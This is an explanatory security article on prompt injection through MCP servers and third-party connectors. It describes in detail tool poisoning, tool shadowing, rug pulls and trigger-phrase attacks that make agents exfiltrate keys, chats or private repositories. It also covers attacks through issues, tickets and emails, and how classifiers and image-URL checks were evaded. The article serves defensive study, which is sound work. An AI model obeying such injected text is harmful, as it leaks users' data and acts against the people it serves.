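# Third-party tool integrations and MCP servers as a route for prompt injection

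## What are connectors and MCP servers, and where do a product's own controls stop?

A third-party integration is software that connects an AI assistant or a coding agent to something outside the conversation, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a company's database. Someone other than the assistant's maker usually wrote it. Integrations come in several kinds. A connector is a product's ready-made link to an outside account. "Plugin" is an older word for much the same thing. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links. Many connectors are built as MCP servers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task.

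Integrations are both useful and risky because they let a model read outside text and act on outside accounts. A language model takes its instructions in ordinary language, so it may follow ordinary text that comes in through an integration as if it were an instruction. Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or the product's maker that the model obeys as an instruction. For example, a stranger could send a message that tells any assistant reading the mailbox to forward the owner's invoices, and the assistant might do it. Some integrations also run code on the user's machine, and that code can do harm without involving the model.

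OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in 2023, in its own format. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 so that a developer could write one server for a service and use it with any assistant. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded under the Linux Foundation. The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits (the code libraries for building clients and servers), a fourfold increase within the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's connectors directory. The release announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog gave a higher download figure, close to half a billion.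 The growth is hard to dispute, but neither download figure is a count of users, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

### One exchange, step by step

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the official specification, defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat app or a code editor. It holds the conversation and decides what enters the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it generates a response. The host runs one client for each server the user has connected, and each client talks only to its own server. The server is the program at the other end of that connection, and it can be very small. The page's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build, with the complicated work left to the host.

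*Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, uses a harmless weather server as its example. An exchange with the server runs as follows.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Here there is one, `get_weather`. It comes with a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, a machine-readable form that sets out the parameters the tool takes. The schema has a single field, for the location, and that field has a description of its own.
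2. The host puts the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the question to the tool's description and, instead of answering, produces a request to call `get_weather` for New York.
4. The host passes the request to the client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The host can first ask the user for permission, and the specification recommends that it does.
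5. The server runs its code and returns a result, in this case a few lines on temperature and cloud. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or requests another call.

The server's author wrote the tool list and the server's code produced the result, so neither comes from the user or the host's maker. A weather server mostly returns numbers, but a mail server returns whatever strangers have sent, so the text may come from people unknown to the server's author. Results can also contain images, audio, links and whole files. Even a failed call adds text to the context, because the specification recommends that hosts give the model a tool's error messages so it can correct its request and retry.

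In conventional software, a programmer writes each function call into the code, but under MCP the model chooses which function to call at run time by reading free text. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that anyone who can write into a field the model reads can influence its decisions without changing any code. An attacker who controls a tool's description can put instructions in it, which researchers call tool poisoning.

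According to the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Each server therefore has its own client, which keeps its messages separate from those of other servers. But the host gathers text from all connected servers in the model's context, where that separation no longer exists, so the model reads a sentence from the weather server alongside the mail server's tools.

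### Local and remote servers

A server can run on the user's computer or remotely. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the local arrangement, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. A local server is therefore an ordinary program and, unless something confines it, can do whatever the user's other programs can do.

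A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP, as a browser reaches a website. The user never has a copy of its code, which the operator can change at any time. But a remote server cannot open the user's files. It receives only what the host sends, although an injected instruction may well be designed to make the host send more. The Model Context Protocol's transport *Overview* (2026) states that messages have the same meaning on both transports, so the steps above apply to either kind of server, and there is no particular reason for the model to treat text from a local server differently from text from a remote one.

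The distinction also explains some of the protocol's early gaps. According to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), its designers had in mind a single desktop application talking to a local process, and many early servers had no authentication. Companies then began to run servers in data centres for many users at once, and the July 2026 revision responds to that change. It drops the opening handshake and the session, so that every request carries all the information a server needs and any copy of the server can answer it. It also tightens authorization and restricts servers' ability to send their own requests to the client, which had worried security people. According to the Model Context Protocol blog's post on the release candidate, a server may now send such requests only while it is processing a request from the client.

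These changes improve the protocol but don't constrain the content it carries. In the new revision, a tool description is still free text written by the server's author, and a tool result is still whatever the server returns.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of prompt injection through outside content, which they named indirect prompt injection. They argued that because applications had begun to feed models arbitrary retrieved text and let them call other services, an attacker could reach a user remotely without touching the user's prompt. They classified the threats using established principles of computer security, then demonstrated attacks on synthetic applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. MCP, which did not yet exist, has since made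 it routine to connect models to outside content and services in this way.

The weakness comes from how a language model receives its context, which is as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism (the operation through which each token influences how the model reads the others), and nothing built into that mechanism separates instructions from data. Hosts do add different special tokens to mark the start of the system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions), the user's message and a tool's result. Developers train models to respect these markers, and for ordinary text this works well enough that most people never notice a problem.

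Markers work less well against someone trying to defeat them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the theoretical case. A token's position encodes its place in the sequence, not who wrote it. The markers come from the same vocabulary as all other text, so hostile text can imitate them. A careful host can strip counterfeit markers from incoming text, which stops the crudest imitations.

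*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides evidence that a subtler kind survives. Researchers wrapped identical passages in the markers of different roles and used them to build probes, which read a model's internal state to find which role it assigns to a passage. Across four model architectures and at every layer, the style of the writing determined the role, whatever markers surrounded it. Injected text inside a tool result therefore registers as user text if it sounds like a user wrote it. Probes show how a model represents a passage, not what it then does, so this finding explains the weakness but doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

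Databases had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains. Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses the usual remedies, such as detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data, and labelling the data. The NCSC objects that each of them tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program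 tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. On this view, a designer should worry at least as much about what a model can do once an attacker has tricked it as about whether an attacker can trick it.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. A design called ASIDE gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the first layer on, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* accepts it as an early example of the separation the paper argues is needed. LLMON trains models on text in typed blocks, where only an explicit call can execute an instruction. Either approach might help a lot with tool results, which a model should treat as data. Tool descriptions are harder because they exist to guide the model's choice of tool, and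 a host that labelled them as inert data would also make them less useful for that purpose.

Conventional input checks do not catch instructions in a tool's response. The weather server's response is valid if its text field contains text, and an instruction to the model is also text. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, lists the failure to distinguish input from instruction as a separate threat category from failures of input validation.

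### Which control sees which part

Most AI products combine several controls of their own. The table shows where each one applies in the exchange.

| Control | What it acts on | Who wrote that | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The whole context, as the model reads it | The product's maker, the user, every server's author, and strangers whose text a server returned | Reliable knowledge of who wrote which part |
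| System prompt | The model's behaviour, through standing text in the context | The product's maker, often before the user connected the server | Anything the maker did not anticipate |
| Input and output filters | Text at the points where the maker placed a filter | The user, the server's author, strangers or the model, depending on the point | Unfiltered points, and what a call will lead to |
| Approval dialogue | One proposed call: the tool's name, its labels and its arguments | The server's author (name and labels) and the model (arguments) | The text that led the model to propose the call, and what the server's code does with it |
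| Sandbox | A process on the user's machine, with its access to files and network | The server's author | Remote servers, and misuse of whatever access the sandbox allows |
| Account permissions | Requests to the outside service that carry the user's access token | The server's code, often at the model's request | Whether the user wanted this particular request |

Training and the system prompt both operate inside the context, where the text they are supposed to guard against also influences the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. That seems right. They make a successful attack less likely, but nobody can inspect a system prompt and conclude that a given server's text will have no effect.

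A filter that scans only the user's messages does not check tool descriptions. Better-placed filters also have limits. The survey *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports that a firewall cannot determine the intent behind a protocol message, and a model's safety filter cannot detect what a tool call will cause downstream. For example, the wording of a request to send a file to an address does not show whether the user wanted it sent. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), still recommends that products treat every tool's output as untrusted and scan it for injected instructions, but warns that the security proxies now available for MCP traffic are immature.

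Approval dialogues involve two kinds of consent, which users can easily confuse. A user first consents to connect an account and then, in many products, approves individual actions. The NSA found that some implementations do not support recorded approvals and that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without a fresh request for consent. A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog stresses that these labels are hints, which clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A dialogue that displays "read-only" may therefore be showing only the server author's claim.

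Persuasion does not work on sandboxes and account permissions. An operating system blocks access to a forbidden file however well the attacker phrased the request, and a mail service refuses to send mail for an access token that permits only reading. Their weakness is that they can be set too broadly. The NSA describes how users of the GitHub MCP server, which connects assistants to the code-hosting service, gave its tools blanket access to act for them across both private and public repositories. With permissions that broad, GitHub cannot distinguish a harmful request from a proper one, since both come with a valid token.

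The protocol itself adds little to these controls. Its specification sets out principles of consent, privacy and tool safety, but the Model Context Protocol overview states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Specifications of this kind use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. On the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification, servers *must* sanitise their outputs, while clients *should* check results before the model receives them and *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The strictest of these duties therefore falls on the server's author, whose honesty and care the host is least able to verify.

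## How can a server instruct the model through its tool descriptions?

The host copies the server's tool list into the model's context, so a dishonest server author can reach the model without breaking into anything. The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Invariant Labs makes security software for AI agents and recommends its own product in the post, but it also published the tool definitions it used so that others could repeat the tests.

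The researchers built a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool also took a third parameter, a text string with a bland name. In the tool's description, below a line about addition, they told the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents in the third parameter without telling the user. One file was the MCP configuration of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. That file often holds credentials for the user's other servers. The other was a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

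Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialogue showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. Invariant Labs put much of the blame on the fact that the model receives the full tool description while the user typically sees a shortened version.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested nearly the same tool on seven hosts in November 2025. Cursor's agent still read the files, and the user still saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop and two coding assistants, Cline and Continue, did not expose the files. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model all three were running, which refused to read them. Cursor was running its default choice of models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the editor from the effect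 of the model.

### Influence before the first call

In the adding test the model called the attacker's tool, but the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an attack can work without that call. Its *Jumping the line* describes a test in which a tool description was written to look like background on the user's computer. The description gave the machine a fictitious operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was really a command that opened the user's home directory to every other account on the machine. The description also listed questions for which the model should use the prefix without calling the tool. The hosts that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

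The November 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol required hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But a tool's description starts to influence the model as soon as the host loads it, which hosts in 2025 did when they connected to the server. By the time a consent dialogue appears, it may concern a different tool on an honest server, and the user has to notice that something is wrong with an otherwise ordinary command.

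Trail of Bits doubts that users will catch a malicious prefix added to a command. Several coding products let people approve commands automatically. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know well, which makes an unfamiliar prefix hard for them to judge. The firm suggests that a server could use the same method to make the model add vulnerabilities to the code it writes or play down security alerts, but the post does not test either possibility.

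A host could reduce the exposure by loading a tool's description only when a task seems to need the tool, but some exposure would remain because the model has to read something about a tool to choose it.

### What the model reads and what the user sees

A server describes each tool in several fields, which differ in when they affect the model and how much of each appears on the user's screen.

A tool's description matters most when the model is deciding what to do. The protocol sets no limit on its length. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that all of them pass the description to the model without checking its content. Users see much less of the description than the model does. According to Huang and colleagues, Cline and Claude's command-line client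 show descriptions on a settings page during setup, but the text is hard to find once work begins. The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model has. A list of tool names would meet that recommendation without revealing that a description was poisoned.

Showing users the full text of tool descriptions would probably help. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65% had only a basic description. A user who expects a line or two on what a tool does has a fair chance of noticing several paragraphs of instructions.

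**The input schema** arrives in the same message as the description, so the model has it from the start, but it matters most when the model fills in the arguments of a call. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that parameter descriptions can also hold arbitrary text. A harmful instruction is less conspicuous there, because readers would expect a parameter description to instruct the model. In the survey of 1,856 tools, 77% of parameter descriptions set operational constraints, such as how the model should fill in a value.

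The approval dialogue usually shows the values the model has filled in but not the schema text that prompted them. Even the displayed values may be incomplete. Huang and colleagues rated how well their seven hosts displayed parameters and gave only Cline a high mark. Cursor and Langflow, a tool for building agents, got low marks, and the other four hosts came in between. Cline's mark may be generous, since they also report that its users have to scroll sideways to read long values. The ratings apply to versions from late 2025, and the displays may well have changed since.

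**Annotations** are labels such as "read-only" that are mainly for the host. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol left each client to decide how much weight to give them. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, uses them to decide when to ask for approval. If a host like that trusted a false label, it might skip the approval request, and the server could do harm without having to manipulate the model. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools had any annotations, so a host could not rely on them for most tools. Some frameworks also pass annotation text to the model, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that models sometimes obeyed instructions placed there.

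**Tool names** are the part of a tool's definition that the user is most likely to see. The model reads the name with the description and repeats the name in every call to the tool. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends a limit of 128 characters, which leaves some room for an instruction, but names face stricter checks than descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which rejected a name as invalid when they put a line break and a hidden comment in it.

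Duplicate names are a bigger problem. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. One framework, Pydantic AI, refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked all 14 before anything reached the model, although its developers did not build the check as a defence against poisoning. Without such a check, a user who recognises the tool's name in a dialogue can't tell which server will receive the call unless the dialogue also shows the server's name.

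### A weather tool that wants a calendar entry

Suppose a user has connected their calendar through a legitimate connector and then adds a free weather server run by a stranger. The server offers one tool, `get_weather`, which takes two text parameters, `location` and `note`. In the tool's description, after the usual line about forecasts, the stranger asks the model to look up the user's next appointment and copy it into `note`, supposedly so that the forecast can cover the right hour.

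The user asks whether they will need an umbrella tomorrow. The model reads the question together with the weather tool's description and calls the calendar tool. The calendar tool is read-only, so the user has allowed it to run without approval. It returns a dentist's appointment, and the model then requests a call to `get_weather`. The host shows an approval dialogue, and the user approves the call because a weather request fits their question.

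| Point in the exchange | What is there |
|---|---|
| What the server sends | The name `get_weather`; a description that covers forecasts and asks for the next appointment; a schema with `location` and `note` |
| What the model sees | Everything the server sent, the calendar's tools, the user's question and the entry "Dentist, 15:00, Mill Road" |
| What the approval dialogue shows | "Weather: get_weather", with the location "Leeds"; the host has folded `note` away |
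| What leaves the machine | `location`: "Leeds"; `note`: "Dentist, 15:00, Mill Road" |

The server returns a real forecast and the model recommends an umbrella. No component has malfunctioned. The calendar service received a permitted read request, the arguments fit the schema, and the user approved the call. A sandbox on the user's machine would have made no difference, because the weather server runs elsewhere.

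If a dialogue had displayed `note` in full, the user could have objected. They might still have approved, since matching a forecast to an appointment is a plausible feature and an honest weather service could ask for the same thing. A reader therefore can't tell from the description's wording whether it is an attack. That depends on whether the user agreed to share their appointments with this particular server, which the exchange doesn't show.

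### Using someone else's tool

The weather server receives the data through its own tool. An attacker can also interfere with a trusted server's tool, which is called tool shadowing. In the second test in Invariant Labs' disclosure, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. They wrote in the adding tool's description that the mail tool had to send every message to one particular address, supposedly to avoid a technical fault. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named, and the change appeared only in the arguments of the call.

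Shadowing lets the attacker use permissions that the malicious server never had. The mail service receives a valid request from a server the user trusts, and any approval dialogue is about that trusted server. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the model and the legitimate mail server as the deputies.

The model never had to call the adding tool for this to work. Researchers call an attack implicit poisoning when the poisoned tool never runs. Implicit poisoning often occurs together with shadowing, as it does in the email test. Shadowing means that one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tool, whereas implicit poisoning can happen with no second server present, for instance when a description changes the commands that a coding agent runs through its built-in terminal. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a system named MCP-ITP that generates implicit attacks automatically,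 so nobody has to write each description by hand.

Implicit poisoning makes an incident hard to reconstruct. A log of tool calls shows that a legitimate mail tool sent a message to a strange address, but it doesn't show the malicious server. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of every tool description that was in the context at the time, including those of tools the model didn't call.

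An attacker can also write an instruction that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool description that has no effect until the user types a chosen phrase. The example is "thank you", which most people will type sooner or later. The model then forwards the conversation so far to the attacker. The trigger could also be a kind of data, such as something that looks like an access key, so that the attacker collects only the valuable conversations. Someone who tries the server for ten minutes without typing the phrase will see normal behaviour, but the instruction is in the description from the start, where anyone who reads the text can find it.

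### A description that changes after approval

In a rug pull, a server shows a harmless description when the user approves it and later sends a harmful one, so even a careful reading at installation won't reveal the attack. Invariant Labs compared this to the long-standing problem of software packages that turn malicious in an update. A rug pull can be easier to carry out, because the operator of a remote server can edit the description at any time, and a local server can contain code that changes its own description without an update.

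A changed tool description takes effect when the host next requests the list of tools. All twelve configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the list at most once per session, so the change takes effect when the user next starts the program. A host could detect the change by storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved text and comparing it each time, but none of the twelve did.

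Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrated an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers. One, which they treated as trusted, could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which they controlled, offered a tool that gave a fact of the day. On its first launch, this server described the tool in one harmless sentence, and the user approved it.

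From the second launch on, the server sent a different description, which contained instructions for the model on using the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The model was to replace the recipient of any message with the attacker's number and append the chats it had listed earlier. The description presented the number as a relay that would forward messages to the right person. Cursor did not notify the user of the change. Some hosts at the time showed a description at installation, but according to Invariant Labs they didn't report later changes.

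When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker and added the chat history. Cursor asked for approval in a dialogue that contained the recipient and the full message. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. Only "Hi" was visible in the message field unless the user scrolled sideways, because the stolen chats began far to the right, and the editor hid the scroll bar.

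The second server didn't have to run its tool or communicate with the WhatsApp server. The data left through WhatsApp, so a firewall that blocked unknown destinations would not have stopped it. Invariant Labs also points out that isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack relied entirely on the model following instructions.

The attack needed some luck, because the agent could leak only chats that an earlier request had already brought into its context, and the user had to send a message through the agent after the description changed. Neither is unusual for someone who uses an assistant to handle their messages. The researchers attacked their own setup, so the demonstration shows that the combination worked in Cursor in the spring of 2025, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using the attack.

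### Twenty-five classes, by entry point

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, collected these attacks and others into a taxonomy of 25 classes, which they are due to present at a security workshop in November 2026. They put two attacks in different classes if either the underlying weakness or the entry point (where hostile text gets in) differs. Sorted by entry point, the classes fall into a few groups of very unequal size, although some classes could reasonably go in more than one group.

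The largest group, around ten attack classes, enters through the tool description. Many of these differ only in how the attacker writes the instruction. It may be in plain English or another language, claim an authority it doesn't have, or take effect only under some condition. The attacker may also split it into pieces or bury it in a very long text. Two classes conceal the instruction, one by encoding it with a simple cipher that the model has to decode, and the other by writing it in characters that the model receives but a person can't see on the screen. Shadowing also belongs to this group.

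A smaller group of attacks uses the rest of the tool list. Some put instructions in the input schema or the annotations, and others manipulate the values the model puts into a call. The group also includes the rug pull and tools that a server registers only after the session has begun. All of this text can reach the model before it starts on the user's task.

Other classes deliver their text while the model is working, through tool results, retrieved documents, streamed responses or server notifications. Even an honest server can pass on hostile text in some of these ways. A few more classes depend on text that persists or moves, for instance from one turn to the next, through stored memory, or from one agent to another. Two classes are mainly theoretical. One would use prompt templates, which none of the tested frameworks exposed. The other is an attack on protocol version negotiation. Testing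 showed that it worked through a false claim of authority, so Shaikh and Montaruli counted its scenario under the class for such claims.

Shaikh and Montaruli describe seven classes as fully new, which overstates their novelty. One is the cross-tool reference, in which an attacker uses one tool's description to direct the model to use another tool for the attacker's purpose. Invariant Labs had already shown in April 2025 that a description could interfere with another server's mail tool. Another is the conditional trigger, which Trail of Bits described the same month. A third is splitting an instruction into pieces, which Shaikh and Montaruli themselves credit a 2023 study of a prompt-hacking competition with cataloguing. Only the use of that technique in MCP metadata is new.

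Three more of the seven are streaming injection, notification injection and dynamic registration. The researchers state openly that they tested these by writing tool descriptions that mentioned the features and measuring whether the model accepted the descriptions as true. No hostile text arrived in a stream or a notification, or with a tool that a server registered mid-session, so the three, as tested, are new wordings of an ordinary poisoned description rather than new mechanisms. The experiments don't show whether the features themselves give an attacker another way in.

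Annotation injection has the best claim to be new because it uses a separate field that a check of descriptions alone would miss. Shaikh and Montaruli call four further classes partly new but say the ideas behind them come from earlier work.

A defender therefore has fewer than 25 places to watch, and 26 of the 45 scenarios target the same one, the description field. The different wordings still matter to anyone who scans for suspicious text, because a filter that looks for English commands will miss the same command in German.

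Shen and colleagues sort their 38 threats by the countermeasure each one needs, which is more useful for deciding which defenses to build. They group poisoned descriptions with duplicate names, because checks on a tool's metadata address both. They group the rug pull with server impersonation, because both need cryptographic proof of who supplied the text and whether it has changed. Comparing the description with the approved text would have caught the WhatsApp attack at the second launch, but not the weather tool, whose description contained the request for the calendar entry from the beginning.

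## How can an honest integration deliver an attacker's instructions?

An honest server can deliver an attacker's instructions because strangers can write text into the service behind it. A server for a code repository returns issues, which anyone can file on a public project. A help-desk server returns customers' tickets, and a web tool returns whatever the page's owner published. Each of these servers works correctly when it passes that text on word for word, including any instructions it contains. Checking a server's tool descriptions does not catch those instructions.

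An attacker can put instructions somewhere the agent will read, such as an email, and wait for the user to ask about it. This doesn't require writing a server or persuading anyone to install one. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but that is of limited use here. A mail server could strip out invisible characters, but it can't remove every sentence that asks for something, because legitimate mail contains requests too. Honest servers can also contain programming errors, as Anthropic's Git server did, but this kind of attack works without them.

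### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needs no poisoned tool. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for an AI agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues through GitHub's official MCP server.

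The agent went through the issues until it reached the hostile one, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public Pacman project, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained details of the private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, which Invariant Labs considered highly aligned.

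The agent could access both public and private repositories, an arrangement the NSA later criticised, so GitHub's permission checks passed at every step. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a careful user could have refused when the agent tried to access a private repository. Invariant Labs doubts that many would, because people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reported that careful approval avoids the problem but that there is no obvious fix.

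Invariant Labs says GitHub can't solve this alone by patching its server, because the server's code has no flaw. That seems right about the code. An access token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, but the user decides what access to grant, and an agent limited to one project is less useful.

A year later, a similar attack worked on one of GitHub's own products with no user in the conversation. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, lets a project's maintainers describe a chore in ordinary language, and an AI agent then does it whenever a chosen event occurs. In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma tested. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read its title and body and replied in a comment.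 The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Instructions hidden in a public issue made it copy private material into its public reply.

The attacker needed no credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. The only human action the attack required was assigning the issue, a routine part of running a project.

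Opinions differ on what caused the leak. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the flaw, and added that GitHub had yet to document it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration. These views are compatible. An agent that replies to public issues rarely needs to read every private repository, and narrower permissions would have prevented this leak. But some workflows need to do both, and better configuration won't help them much.

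GitLost is unlikely to be an isolated case, because many automated agents work under similar conditions. *GitInject* (2026) examines agents in build pipelines, the systems that test and release software. These agents read issues from anonymous users, descriptions of proposed changes, web pages, and comments in other people's code. They also hold a token for the repository and can run commands, so an injected instruction could do more than leak data.

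### Support tickets in a live database

Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. In mid-2025, security researchers at General Analysis described how a support ticket could turn that agent against the database's owner. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", publicised their work in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), which quotes the central part of the scenario.

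A company keeps its support tickets in the same database as its private records. An attacker posing as a customer submits a ticket that contains instructions. Later, a developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's ticket and follows the instructions, querying the private tables and writing what it finds into the ticket, where the attacker can read it like any other reply.

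The database used row-level security, a set of rules that determines which rows each user may see, to stop customers from reading other people's data. These rules applied to the attacker throughout, but they did not apply to the agent because it connected through a privileged role, `service_role`. The agent could therefore read everything on the attacker's behalf, without the attacker having to defeat the rules.

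In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. The company wrote that the rules remain fully enforced, but that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. That concession leaves little to dispute, and the distinction would not matter to a customer whose records leaked. Supabase also stated that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through its MCP server.

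The company openly described its attempts to fix the problem in the server. It wrapped query results in a warning that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

In this scenario, Supabase's read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the private rows to the ticket. The company still regards prompt injection as the main concern in that mode. The rows still enter the model's context, and another connected tool might be able to send them out.

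Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of real customers) and to use a development copy or anonymised data instead. That would work, but Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no development copy and work directly on the live database. These people most need the advice but are probably the least likely to follow it.

### An email that nobody has to open

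Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions by retrieving relevant passages from the user's mail and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found a way to steal data through this retrieval. An attacker sends an employee one email, and the employee doesn't have to open it or click anything. Once Copilot retrieves the email, the instructions inside can make it leak internal data that it has also retrieved. Aim Labs named this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company leads the model to use data that the sender has no right to see.

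Unlike the GitHub server, Copilot had safeguards against this attack. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a classifier trained to detect injected instructions and a filter that redacted links, which can carry data out. The attack evaded both. Each may well have stopped many cruder attempts, but the attacker could choose the wording of the email and the form of the link to get past them.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published in June. Analysts at the time found no sign that criminals had used the flaw, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025).

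Four months is slow for a serious flaw, but Microsoft could fix it for everyone because it controls the retrieval, the model's instructions and the display of answers. When a user connects GitHub's server to Anthropic's desktop app, no single company controls all three.

### Documents and mail in ChatGPT

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a user who has connected Google Drive to ChatGPT. The user receives a document from someone else, uploads it to the chat and asks for a summary. The document contains instructions, in white type one pixel high, for the model to skip the summary, search the user's Google Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use) and put the keys into the web address of an image. To display the image, the chat window requests that address from the image's server, and the attacker finds the keys in the server's log.

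OpenAI knew that images could leak data this way, so ChatGPT submits an image's address to a safety check before displaying it. The check blocked Zenity's first attempt. The researchers then moved their image to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which lets customers log requests for the files they store, and the check accepted the new address. Zenity's name for the attack, "0click", slightly overstates it because the victim has to upload the file, though people often upload other people's documents.

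ChatGPT's deep research agent compiles reports by browsing the web and the user's connected accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an email with hidden text made the agent leak data from a connected Gmail inbox while it worked on an ordinary task. The agent sent the data to the attacker directly from OpenAI's servers. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and the traffic never crossed the network of the user's employer, so the employer's monitoring could not have detected it.

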